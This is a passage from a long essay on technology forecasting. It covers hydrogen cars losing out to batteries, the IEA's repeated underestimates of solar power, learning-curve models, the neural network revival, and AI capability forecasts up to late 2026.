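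Federal support lasted another fifteen years. The U.S. Department of Energy's *FY 2024 Merit Review and Peer Evaluation Report* gives the 2024 budget for hydrogen and fuel cells as $393.9 million, about the same as the inflation-adjusted annual average under Bush's programme. By then the department was concentrating on heavy trucks, industry and energy storage. In October 2025 it cancelled up to $1.2 billion for a hydrogen project in California.

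Americans bought or leased only 233 hydrogen cars in the first eight months of 2026. In February a failure in the hydrogen gas supply shut 21 California stations, and nine were still shut because of it in October. Another company closed two stations permanently. Prices at the largest chain fell from $36 a kilogram to between $26 and $30, but filling a 5.6-kilogram tank still costs at least $146. For a car that goes 350 miles on a tank, that is the same cost per mile as a 30-mile-per-gallon car using petrol at more than $12 a gallon.

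Hydrogen cars have also struggled in Europe. Toyota plans to sell a hydrogen pickup there in 2028, but the refuelling network it would depend on has gained one station in three years (Popa, 2026, *Toyota's hydrogen pickup beats its electric one on every number*). *When Hydrogen Transportation Assets Become Liabilities* (Barnard, 2026) describes the auction of a working station in northern Germany that drew no bids at a minimum price of €246,000. The buyer would also have had to dismantle and remove the station. Barnard is a persistent critic of hydrogen and picks his examples accordingly.

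### How the battery took the job

Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991, for video cameras. They were far too expensive for cars, but small devices need little capacity. At $1,000 per kilowatt-hour, the 50 watt-hours in a laptop cost $50, which a buyer might not notice, while a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery would cost $60,000.

Hundreds of millions of people who bought consumer electronics paid for the improvement of lithium batteries before any carmaker needed them. The first Tesla, in 2008, ran on nearly 7,000 cells of the type used in laptops. As output grew, the price of a car's battery pack fell from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to a little over $100 in 2025, a pattern known as a learning curve. A 60-kilowatt-hour pack now costs about $6,600, half the estimated cost of an 80-kilowatt Mirai fuel cell, excluding the hydrogen tank. Carmakers sold more than ten million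 battery cars in 2024.

Fuel cells had no market to grow in like the one laptops gave batteries. Industry representatives told the GAO in 2008 that the government's focus on cars had left little funding for portable and stationary fuel cells, which companies might have sold sooner. More funding for these uses would probably have helped, but a market of a few thousand forklifts was too small to drive comparable progress.

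Hydrogen also lost much of its environmental appeal. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated in 2025 that a hydrogen car sold in Europe that year would emit 175 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre over its life, compared with 63 grams for a battery car, according to InsideEVs. Producers still make most hydrogen from natural gas. The remaining advantage for drivers is that a hydrogen car refuels in under five minutes.

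### What mattered most

Trucks help to separate the effect of competition from batteries from that of missing stations. Many trucks return to the same depot every night, and one truck takes 40 to 80 kilograms of hydrogen per fill, compared with 1 to 5 for a car, so a modest fleet can keep a station busy. If missing stations had been the main obstacle, hydrogen should have done much better in trucks. In the first half of 2026, companies worldwide bought about 530 fuel-cell trucks, 55% fewer than a year earlier, and 158,000 battery trucks (Bergenson, 2026, *Global Fuel-Cell Truck Sales Plunge 55% as Battery-Electric Trucks Surge*). The comparison is imperfect because many battery trucks work short routes that suit them, but a lack of stations can't easily explain a ratio of about 300 to one.

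Competition from battery cars was probably the largest cause. If batteries had stayed at their 2010 price, governments that wanted cars without exhaust fumes would have had little choice but hydrogen, and sales might have reached the hundreds of thousands or more. Hydrogen cars would probably still have missed the 2020 date, because the fuel would have been expensive and there would have been few stations.

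Poor refueling infrastructure was the second most important reason hydrogen cars stalled. It kept sales too low for factories to reach the volumes that would have cut costs, and it left drivers without fuel when one supplier failed. Physical limits mattered mostly indirectly, through cost. Because electrolysis and fuel cells lose energy, cheaper renewable electricity would help battery cars more, and hydrogen's low density made it expensive to move and store.

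Lack of federal money was the least important cause of the stall. The GAO found that nearly a quarter of the federal hydrogen programme's funds from 2004 to 2006 went to projects that members of Congress had chosen, most of them outside its research plan, and that tight budgets had delayed some targets. But carmakers were spending far more than the government, and a bigger federal programme would not have eliminated the energy losses in electrolysis or stopped the laptop sales that were driving improvements in batteries.

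### Where hydrogen may still be useful

Hydrogen has better prospects where a battery cannot do the same job. Steelmakers use carbon from coal to strip the oxygen from iron ore, which releases carbon dioxide. Hydrogen can also remove the oxygen, producing water instead. The U.S. Department of Energy (2025) reports a demonstration that processed one tonne of ore a week and could cut emissions by up to 90%. A large steelworks makes several million tonnes of steel a year, so the method is still far from commercial scale.

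The chemical industry already uses huge quantities of hydrogen, mainly to make ammonia for fertiliser. Batteries cannot replace that hydrogen because it becomes part of the ammonia, so the task is to make hydrogen without fossil fuels at a price farmers can afford.

The case for hydrogen in heavy transport is weaker than in 2018, when *Synergies of sector coupling* recommended reserving it for long journeys and heavy vehicles. *Heavy-Duty Fuel Cell System Cost* (Gibbons and Kleen, 2026) projects that a truck's fuel cell system will cost $155 per kilowatt, or about $43,000 for 275 kilowatts. Hydrogen, or fuels made from it, may be more useful for ships and long-distance aircraft, because batteries that could power an ocean crossing are still far too heavy.

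## Solar power and neural networks, which did better than expected

Laptop buyers paid for improvements to the batteries that beat hydrogen as a way to power cars. Solar panels also became cheap because people kept buying them while they were expensive. The world's best-known energy forecaster underestimated them for two decades. Neural networks were an even bigger surprise, because most AI researchers had lost interest in them by the 2000s.

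### What the energy agency projected

The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in its *World Energy Outlook 2004* that North America would have 3 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2010 and 32 GW in 2030. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, though solar panels reach their full output only in strong sun. The 2010 figure was about right, but the US alone had 236 GW by the end of 2024, according to *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2025). The IEA expected India to have a total of 1 GW in 2030, but India installed about 33 GW in 2024 alone.

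Later editions started from higher figures and made the same mistake. The table compares several IEA projections of world solar capacity with what happened.

| IEA projection | For the year | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference scenario, late 2000s | 2010 | 10 GW | About 40 GW |
| Reference scenario, late 2000s | 2020 | 30 GW | 773 GW |
| 2010 Outlook | 2017 | 85 GW | About 400 GW |
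| 2010 Outlook | 2024 | 180 GW | 2,276 GW |
| 2016 Outlook | 2025 | 715 GW | Almost 3,000 GW |
| 2020 Outlook | 2025 | 1,319 GW | Almost 3,000 GW |

The 2017 comparison comes from the broadcaster DW, and the latest totals come from *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026) by IEA-PVPS, a solar research programme hosted by the IEA. According to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, the world reached 180 GW in January 2015, a level projected for 2024. Some of the gap arises because energy modellers usually count what a solar plant can feed into the grid, while industry counts the rated power of its panels, which can be up to twice as much. That difference could explain much of the miss in the last row, but not a twelvefold miss.

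*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* (Koomey) describes a recurring error in the forecasts. Each new edition corrected its starting point to match the latest sales, then assumed that yearly installations would stay about level. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) reports that the IEA assumed growth of 16–32% a year for 1998–2010, when actual growth averaged 38%. Over ten years, growth of 19% a year multiplies capacity nearly sixfold, and growth of 38% multiplies it 25-fold.

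The IEA defends itself by saying that it was not forecasting. Its *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) presents several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast", and the agency has usually based its main scenarios on policies already in place. Pielke (2025), in *Hits and Misses*, accepts the distinction but points out that scenarios still have to be plausible to be useful. This defence also fails for the scenarios that work backwards from a climate goal. In the IEA's 2022 net-zero emissions plan, yearly solar installations peak at 657 GW in 2040, according to pv magazine, but the world installed 698 GW in 2025.

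Enthusiasts were too cautious as well. The IEA's 2010 roadmap, *Solar Photovoltaic Energy*, set out a vision of 3,000 GW of solar capacity by 2050, which the world reached about 25 years early. Creutzig found that even Greenpeace's scenarios from 2007 to 2010 were too low. The IEA underestimated solar, whose price fell as people bought more of it, but it forecast total energy demand much better, and its climate-goal scenarios have overestimated nuclear power since 2010.

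### Learning curves

The engineer T. P. Wright described this pattern for aircraft in 1936. In a learning curve, the cost of a unit falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative output, the total ever made, doubles:

cost = starting cost × (cumulative output ÷ starting output)^(−α)

The exponent α determines how fast cost falls, since each doubling of output multiplies cost by 2^(−α). If cost falls 20% per doubling, a typical figure, then 2^(−α) = 0.8 and α is about 0.32. After ten doublings, output has grown 1,024-fold and cost has fallen to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its original level.

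Creutzig estimates that solar panel prices fall about 23% each time capacity doubles, and since 2000 they have fallen about as much as this rate predicts, or slightly more. World capacity was 1.25 GW in 2000, according to the Earth Policy Institute, so reaching almost 3,000 GW took a little over 11 doublings. At 23% each, the price should have fallen to about 5% of its 2000 level. It fell from roughly $5 a watt to between 10 and 30 cents, or 2–6% of that level.

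A good fit between production and cost does not prove that production causes the savings. If output grows by a steady percentage every year and cost falls by a steady percentage every year for unrelated reasons, the data will follow the same curve. This matters most to governments that subsidise early sales, because if production does not cause the savings, they could have waited and bought cheap panels later. Germany guaranteed owners a high price for their solar power, and IEA-PVPS's *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications* (2011) reports that Germany and Italy accounted for 69% of the 14.2 GW that member countries installed in 2010. Factories grew to meet that demand, and Creutzig thinks the faster early sales caused the price to fall.

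Each doubling is also harder to achieve than the last. The world's solar capacity doubled in less than three years up to the end of 2024, but doubling 3,000 GW at 700 GW a year would take more than four years. TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead* reports that the trade body SolarPower Europe expects installations to fall to 612 GW in 2026.

### Why some designs improve faster

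McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a model of why the percentage differs between products. A product in the model consists of many parts, each with its own cost. Inventors improve it by trial and error:

1. They pick a part at random.
2. They list every part that a change to it would affect, including the part itself. The number on the list is d.
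3. They try a new version of all d parts, each with a random new cost.
4. They keep the new versions if the d parts together cost less than before, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

Suppose each part of a product can cost anything from 0 to 1, and inventors have reduced every part's cost to 0.1. If a change affects only one part, a random new version is cheaper 10% of the time. If it affects two, their new costs have to add up to less than 0.2, which happens 2% of the time. With four parts, the chance is about 0.1%. Products whose parts depend heavily on one another therefore improve slowly, because making one part cheaper usually makes another more expensive.

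In the long run the model produces a learning curve with α = 1/(γ × d), where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. Taking γ as 1, and using output to stand for the number of attempts, gives these results:

| Parts affected by each change (d) | Fall in cost per doubling | Cost after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% of the start |
| 3 | 21% | 10% |
| 10 | 7% | 50% |

The total number of parts doesn't affect the long-run rate of improvement. If some parts are more interconnected than others, the slowest-improving part eventually accounts for most of the cost, and progress comes in occasional jumps.

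The model implies that modular products, whose parts engineers can change separately, should get cheaper faster. In a solar panel, for example, cutting the silicon into thinner slices with a new saw has little effect on the glass or the frame, and an installer can use the same panel on a roof or in a desert power station. A nuclear plant is much less modular.

Solar's 23% learning rate matches a γ × d of about 2.7, but this is weak support, because nobody can measure γ separately and some value of it will fit any curve. McNerney and colleagues proposed a stronger test: map the dependencies between components in many products and see whether the more interdependent products improved more slowly. Their model also assumes that inventors guess blindly and learn nothing from earlier attempts. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that models of this kind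 leave out the exchange between science and technology.

### Neural networks before and after 2012

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total on, usually after applying a simple function to it. To train the network, a programmer shows it an example, measures the error in its answer, and uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to reduce the error. Training repeats this for millions of examples.

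Researchers knew all this by the late 1980s, and in the 1990s banks used neural networks to read handwritten amounts on cheques. But networks with many layers were hard to train, data sets were small and computers were slow. In the 2000s most machine-learning researchers preferred other methods, such as support vector machines, which worked well with little data and had a tidier mathematical theory. A small group around Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on neural networks, partly with Canadian research money.

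Neural networks had their breakthrough in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. A program failed on a photograph if the right label was not among its five best guesses. The network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton failed on 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used other methods. Krizhevsky had trained the network in under a week on two gaming graphics cards that cost about $500 each. Within three years, the best networks made fewer errors on the test than a person who had practised it.

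The network was much larger than its predecessors, but its basic design dated from the 1980s. This suggested that earlier networks had mostly lacked data and computing power. In 2017 researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed that errors in translation, speech recognition and image recognition fell along smooth curves as the data grew. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, measured the same kind of curve for language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text:

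prediction error ∝ (computing power used in training)^(−0.05)

This relationship has the same form as a learning curve, but with a much smaller exponent. Ten times the computing power cuts the error by only 11%, and a thousand times cuts it by 29%. But developers were increasing the computing power of their largest training runs about fourfold every year, and small gains in predicting text brought large gains in what the models could do. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training text, and that model size and training text should grow together.

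These curves let OpenAI forecast GPT-4's prediction error from test models that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. They don't show which abilities will appear at a given error, when a model will match a human expert, or whether the supply of chips, power and ideas will keep up.

### When experts expected human-level AI

Kurzweil was far more optimistic than most AI researchers in 2005. According to Richard Jones on Soft Machines, he expected superhuman AI in 2029. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 41% of those polled thought computers would need over fifty more years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought computers never would.

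*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was a 50% chance by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. A larger series of surveys, led by Katja Grace, asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey. Despite six years of rapid progress, it was only one year earlier, 2060, in the 2022 survey, but it moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

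Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, compare this shift with other forecasts. Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power now give dates in the 2030s for human-level AI, and some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected it within one to four years of early 2026. Sarma and colleagues treat the agreement between methods as stronger evidence than any one method. This agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because all these forecasters had seen the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two Grace surveys.

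The survey answers also depend heavily on wording. When Grace's team asked about automating all jobs instead of all tasks, the median date was 2116, down from 2164 in the survey a year earlier. The 69-year gap between the dates for all tasks and all jobs suggests that many respondents had no settled view, since the two questions are so similar.

As of December 2026, Kurzweil's date looks much better than the surveys' forecasts. AI systems often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. They do not yet match experts at most intellectual work, and robots remain far behind people at physical work, but his date is still three years away. In 2002 Kurzweil also bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass for human in a set of two-hour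 interviews by 2029. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, people who chatted with a person and a language model for five minutes each picked the model as the human 73% of the time. The bet's interviews are much longer, but few people would now bet on Kapor.

Kurzweil was less accurate about how it would happen. He expected engineers to learn how the brain works from increasingly detailed scans, eventually made by nanobots in the brain's blood vessels. Nobody built the nanobots, and developers instead trained networks on text from the Internet. His date held up because he based it mainly on the falling price of computing, a trend he had measured.

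### What solar panels and neural networks shared

Both technologies repeat a simple unit many times. A solar farm contains millions of nearly identical cells, and a neural network performs the same multiplication and addition billions of times, which is the kind of work that graphics chips do fastest. A manufacturer or programmer can therefore apply one improvement to every unit.

Tests were also quick. A factory can flash a lamp at a finished panel and measure its output in seconds, and a programmer can score a trained network on new images in minutes. Durability was an exception. Makers can't wait 25 years to see whether a panel lasts, so they age panels artificially with heat and damp.

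People paid for both technologies long before they were good enough for their main use. Solar cells powered satellites from 1958, then calculators and remote telephone relays, before German households bought them at subsidised prices. Neural networks made money by improving speech recognition, photo search and online advertising years before anyone could sell a chatbot.

Finally, both used technology that another industry was already making cheaper. Video gamers paid for better graphics chips for more than a decade before AI researchers became important customers. Solar manufacturers took silicon, equipment and methods from the chip industry, but this help was less reliable. When solar demand outgrew the chip industry's leftover silicon, the price of purified silicon rose above $400 a kilogram in 2008, and panel prices barely fell for several years. Panel prices dropped again once companies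 had built silicon plants for the solar market.

### Whether these features were picked in hindsight

Any two successful technologies will have something in common, whether or not it explains their success. For example, the first practical solar cell and the first well-known neural network both date from the 1950s, which is not a plausible reason that they did well.

People made the main arguments about solar before they knew the result. *Solar Generation IV* (2007), by Greenpeace and the European solar trade association EPIA, pointed out that growth had already passed the IEA's projections. Both organizations had an interest in promoting solar, but they were right. McNerney and colleagues published their model in 2009, when the world had about 24 GW of solar. Capacity has doubled nearly seven times since, and panel prices have fallen at least as fast as the earlier curve implied.

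The features also fit technologies other than solar power and neural networks fairly well. DNA sequencing machines do the same small job millions of times, laboratories can check the results quickly and will pay for them, and the price collapsed. Fuel cells are stacks of identical units that engineers can test quickly, but they had no sizable early market, and their cost fell too slowly. Medicine changed slowly even though sequencing became cheap, so the features may predict how cheap a product becomes but not what people will gain from it.

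The objection is stronger for neural networks. In 2005 hardly anyone trained them on graphics chips, and few customers paid for them. Support vector machines ran on the same cheap computers and also gave quick test results, so a forecaster could not have used the list to choose between the two methods. By 2020 a forecaster could have chosen, because researchers had published curves that anyone could extend. Yet most of the experts Grace's team surveyed in 2022 gave almost the same dates as in 2016.

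## What the cases have in common and where they differ

By 2020 a forecaster could have extended published curves for solar panels and neural networks. Seven forecasts from the earlier cases failed, for a mixture of reasons. In the table below, the first bottleneck would have been enough on its own to make the technology miss its forecast date. The second added the most further delay. Delays run from the end of the forecast year to the technology's arrival, or to December 2026 if it is still stalled.

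| Technology | Forecast date | State at that date | First bottleneck | Second bottleneck | What ended the stall | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2025 | Laboratory tools that moved single atoms | Physical: reliability and scale | Funding: money went to other work | Nothing yet | 1 so far |
| Gene therapy for haemophilia B | 2010 | No approved treatment | Conceptual: unexplained immune reaction | Funding: wary investors | Steroids and better vectors | About 12 |
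| Household robots | 2020 | Floor cleaners | Physical: reliability in unprepared homes | Conceptual: no proven way to teach hands | Nothing yet | 6 so far |
| Driverless taxis | 2020 | One public service, in Phoenix | Physical: reliability in rare situations | Funding: backers quit | More driving data, and remote helpers | About 4 |
| Driverless army vehicles | 2015 | Almost none | Physical: unfamiliar ground | Funding: high cost | Nothing yet | 11 so far |
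| Genome-based drugs for common diseases | 2020 | Very few | Conceptual: thousands of weak variants | Physical: slow clinical trials | Nothing yet for most diseases | 6 so far |
| Hydrogen cars | 2020 | On sale, with few buyers | Physical: costly fuel cells and few stations | Rival technology: battery cars | Nothing, and batteries took the market | 6 so far |

Removing one bottleneck often exposes another. In the model of McNerney and colleagues, after a rare big improvement in a product's slowest-improving part, the next-slowest part limits how fast the product improves for a while. Gene therapy followed this pattern. Doctors learned to control the immune reaction, and companies then struggled to sell the treatments.

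The next table shows how five suggested patterns apply to the seven cases and to the two technologies that beat their forecasts. The marks are judgements, and another reader might change several.

| Technology | Forecaster extrapolated an input | Tests slow, costly or dangerous | Worked once, not thousands of times | Money or law lengthened the delay after a failure | Useful part came another way |
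|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gene therapy | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Household robots | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Driverless taxis | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Driverless army vehicles | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Genome-based drugs | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Hydrogen cars | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
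| *Solar power* | No | No | No | No | No |
| *Neural networks* | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |

### Extrapolating an input

Genomics is the clearest case of forecasters seeing an input improve and assuming the output would follow. Collins reported that sequencing costs had fallen about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009, but called the effects on clinical medicine "modest". Similarly, Bill Gates expected cheaper sensors and shared software to make household robots common. Sensors did become cheap, but robots still could not cope with an unfamiliar kitchen. Kurzweil based his date for nanotechnology on a general rate of progress, whereas Drexler had no trend to extend.

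The other four forecasts were not based on an input. Friedmann based the gene therapy forecast on early results in animals and patients, and carmakers based theirs for driverless cars largely on demonstrations. The US government set targets for army vehicles and hydrogen cars.

Extrapolating an input can also work, as it has so far for Kurzweil's predicted date for human-level AI. The IEA's solar power forecasts were wrong because the agency refused to extend a trend. Genome forecasters wrongly assumed that sequencing was the only thing missing, when researchers also didn't know what most variants do.

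Trends may be better for predicting when something will happen than whether it will. Fye (2013) found that forecasts based on measured data were the most accurate, but experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually.

### Slow, costly or dangerous tests

Slow, expensive or dangerous testing held back more of these technologies than any other problem. CBN's researchers ran hundreds of trials in a microscope near absolute zero, and Waymo had to drive hundreds of millions of miles to measure its death rate. In gene therapy, harm could appear long after a trial seemed to be over. *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* reports that a sixth child treated for X-linked SCID developed leukaemia about fifteen years after the first five cases.

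Armies cannot rehearse a real war. Margarita Konaev, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the government technology news site FedScoop that technical problems are especially serious for ground operations. Cities at war present many situations that a system's training did not cover, and an Army engineer told FedScoop that labelling the data to prepare for them is very expensive.

In the model of McNerney and colleagues, progress depends on the number of attempts, which suggests why slow tests matter so much. When each change affects three parts, inventors need about 1,000 attempts to cut the cost to a tenth. That takes a little over three months at ten attempts a day and about 83 years at one a month. Real teams run tests in parallel and learn from failures, so the true gap is smaller.

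Hydrogen cars are the exception, because engineers can run a fuel cell on a bench for the 5,000-hour lifetime target in about seven months. Household robots fit the pattern only partly, because developers can test them quickly and safely in a laboratory but not in a home with children.

### Working once and working every time

A product has to work every day, not just once like a demonstration. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects teams' own explanations of their errors in the 2015 rescue contest. Behaviours that had worked perfectly in the laboratory became erratic at a test site with a supposedly identical setup. The winning team, KAIST, had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Atkeson and colleagues' humanoid ran for hours, or at most days, before a component failed.

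Robots still have this problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) contrasts an 89.4% success rate in simulated manipulation with 12% on household tasks. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* identifies the two tests as RLBench and BEHAVIOR-1K. Many readers took the gap for one between simulation and real homes, but BEHAVIOR-1K is also a simulation. Its chores involve many more steps, and a robot that succeeds at each step 89.4% of the time would complete 19 steps in a row with this probability:

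0.894¹⁹ ≈ 0.12

The tests differ in other ways, so the close match is partly luck, but it shows how a respectable success rate on short tasks can turn into failure on long ones.

Driverless taxis became usable before they were perfectly reliable, because a stopped car can wait for help. Hubbard, citing regulatory filings, reports that remote staff helped Waymo's cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200 miles. Early neural networks also made many mistakes, but a wrong label on a photograph seldom hurts anyone.

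This pattern doesn't explain hydrogen cars, which run reliably if their owners can find fuel. It doesn't explain genome-based drugs either, because for most common diseases researchers had no working drug whose success they could repeat. Gene therapy fits partly, because the Paris treatment worked in most of the boys but later gave some of them leukaemia.

### Money and law

Neither money nor law is the first bottleneck in any row, though funding is the second bottleneck in four. Law lengthened delays mainly after an accident, and usually not by much. For example, in January 2003 the FDA halted gene therapy trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells, and it eased the halt that April, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*.

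Waymo is a current example. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that the state barred its driverless cars from freeways starting 11 November 2026, after three cars drove into a closed construction zone and, a day later, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May, after similar incidents, and resumed them in late July. Hubbard's figures suggest that this earlier pause did it little harm. Weekly rides in California were about 13% below April's peak in July and August, but had passed that peak by September. After the November order, Waymo still provided more than half a million passenger trips a week on ordinary streets.

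Cost and technical difficulty can be hard to separate. In Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*, Army acquisition chief Heidi Shyu called the goal of making a third of combat vehicles unmanned "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and too difficult. Army vehicles therefore fit the pattern only partly. Hydrogen cars also fit only partly, because Congress restored most of the money that the Obama administration tried to cut.

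Three technologies do not fit the pattern. Governments withheld funding from Drexler's nanotechnology before any experiment had failed, while funding for genome research and household robots continued despite disappointments.

### Arriving by another route

Battery cars did what hydrogen cars were expected to do. Nanotechnology's useful products came from chemistry, and companies often sold them without the word "nano". *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* gives the example of Sony, which marketed screens with quantum dots as "Triluminos".

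Home robots arrived as floor cleaners, while humanoids are mostly used elsewhere. According to 2025 figures from the research firm IDC, cited in the Chinese article *Humanoid robot shipments surge but few enter homes* (Wu, 2026), 36.8% of humanoids shipped went to entertainment and commercial shows, 24.6% to education and research, and very few to household service.

Driverless taxis don't fit the pattern, because they arrived in the form that was forecast. Gene therapy, genome medicine and army vehicles fit it partly. Patients with haemophilia B can now choose between a gene therapy and rival drugs. Cheap sequencing transformed prenatal testing more than drug development, and soldiers got small remote-controlled robots for bomb disposal.

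The pattern is also easy to satisfy, because almost any large research effort produces something useful. Even neural networks partly fit it, since researchers revived them under the name "deep learning".

### Delays that ended and delays that remain

The stalled technologies that recovered did so when researchers got a missing tool, more data or a specific piece of knowledge. Neural networks advanced quickly once graphics chips and large sets of labelled photographs were available. Driverless taxis needed millions of miles of driving, and gene therapists needed to learn why treated liver cells were dying. *The Era of Gene Therapy* counts 55 approved gene therapy products by the end of 2024, under a broad definition that includes altered immune cells for cancer.

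In genome medicine, larger studies have found the variants that were missing in 2010, but researchers still have to work out what most of them do and then wait for clinical trials. Hydrogen cars may never become widespread, because a better fuel cell would not remove the battery car's advantage.

Experts disagree about whether more data will be enough for household robots. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics considers the idea fundamentally flawed. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that the methods that worked for language do not work for robots. By contrast, Physical Intelligence said its latest model had nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not trained on. Wu quotes Qian Dongqi, chairman of the robot maker Ecovacs, predicting humanoids in homes in three to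 five years.

People working on a stalled technology often cannot tell a temporary limit from a permanent one, because at an early stage both look like repeated failure with crude tools. In the comments on *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, an online essay, a physicist who did a doctorate with scanning tunnelling microscopes argues that atoms are too sticky and erratic for Drexler's method. Another commenter replies that an early ironworker could have made the same complaint about iron gears.

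### How a critic might classify two cases

A critic could argue that nanotechnology stalled mainly for lack of funding. In *Dear Mr. President*, Drexler complained that short-term work had diverted resources from molecular machines. The New Atlantis noted that the federal government had not funded even the exploratory experiments that the National Research Council recommended in 2006. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* adds that private investors had little reason to step in, because the research might take 10–20 years and rivals could copy the results.

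IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology* accepts that politics may have shaped the budget but doubts that money explains the lack of experiments. Lack of money alone would have been enough to miss the 2025 date, but the table lists the physical bottleneck first because CBN's remaining problems with reliability and scale suggest that even a well-funded programme would have missed it.

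A critic could argue that caution was the main reason gene therapy stalled. *Gene Therapy for Retinal Degenerative Diseases* says the early tragedies slowed development while researchers, clinicians and regulators grappled with them. After Avigen gave up on its haemophilia B treatment in 2004, a bolder company might have tried steroids, which doctors had prescribed for decades and which eventually proved to be the remedy. But nobody yet knew that the immune system was attacking the treated liver cells, so doctors had no clear reason to choose steroids. The FDA's 2003 halt did not apply to Avigen's treatment, which used a different virus and did not involve blood stem cells.

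### What seven cases cannot show

The cases are few, and most are famous because they disappointed. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that writers tend to list successes or failures depending on whether they want to show that long-range forecasting works or that it doesn't.

With so few cases, an apparent pattern can easily be a coincidence. Suppose each of the five patterns is true of half of all technologies, whether or not they stall, and that the patterns are unrelated. The chance that a particular pattern fits at least five of the seven cases is 29/128, or about 23%. The chance that at least one of the five patterns does so is:

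1 − (1 − 0.23)⁵ ≈ 0.72

Finding slow tests in five cases is therefore weak evidence by itself. Comparing these cases with solar power and neural networks adds little, because quick testing was on the list of features drawn from those two successes. The better reason to take the pattern seriously is that slow tests plausibly reduce the number of attempts.

The length of the delays also depends on which forecast is used. Nanotechnology is one year late by Kurzweil's date. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* attributes a forecast of assemblers within 30 years to Drexler's 1986 book, and by that forecast nanotechnology is ten years late. Driverless taxis are about four years late if a service in part of a large city is enough, and at least six years late by Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis.

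Explanations written after the event also favour causes that left visible evidence. Battery cars visibly beat hydrogen cars, so competition from them is an easy explanation for hydrogen's failure. If battery prices had stopped falling in 2010, historians might now blame hydrogen storage tanks instead, although the tanks would have been the same.

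## Which bottlenecks apply to building advanced AI

AI developers have a working version of their technology that gets predictably better as they spend more on it, which nobody had for the technologies in the seven predictions at the time of the forecasts. AI developers could still lack an essential idea, run short of chips or electricity, or lose their investors.

### Whether the method works

Drexler published his idea for molecular manufacturing in 1981, and nobody has yet built even a crude nanofactory that engineers could improve. AI developers, by contrast, can reduce their systems' errors by training larger networks on more data, and they can predict the size of the reduction from tests on small models.

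AI's mathematical results in autumn 2026 show how far it has advanced. On 26 October OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis said that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and many other results had assumed it. A computer checked the proof line by line, and researchers posted simpler versions within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that one of its internal models had found the core of another refutation on 16 October with no human input. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from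 1859.

Ordinary mathematicians use AI too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in its *Data Insights* that mathematicians acknowledged using AI in 25% of new papers posted online in August 2026, up from 4% in April. In 6% of papers, they credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Most intellectual work can't be checked this way. In November, Epoch AI's staff tested six models on real tasks from their own jobs. According to Epoch's *Our latest work*, none met the standard the staff expect of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's combined index of AI tests.

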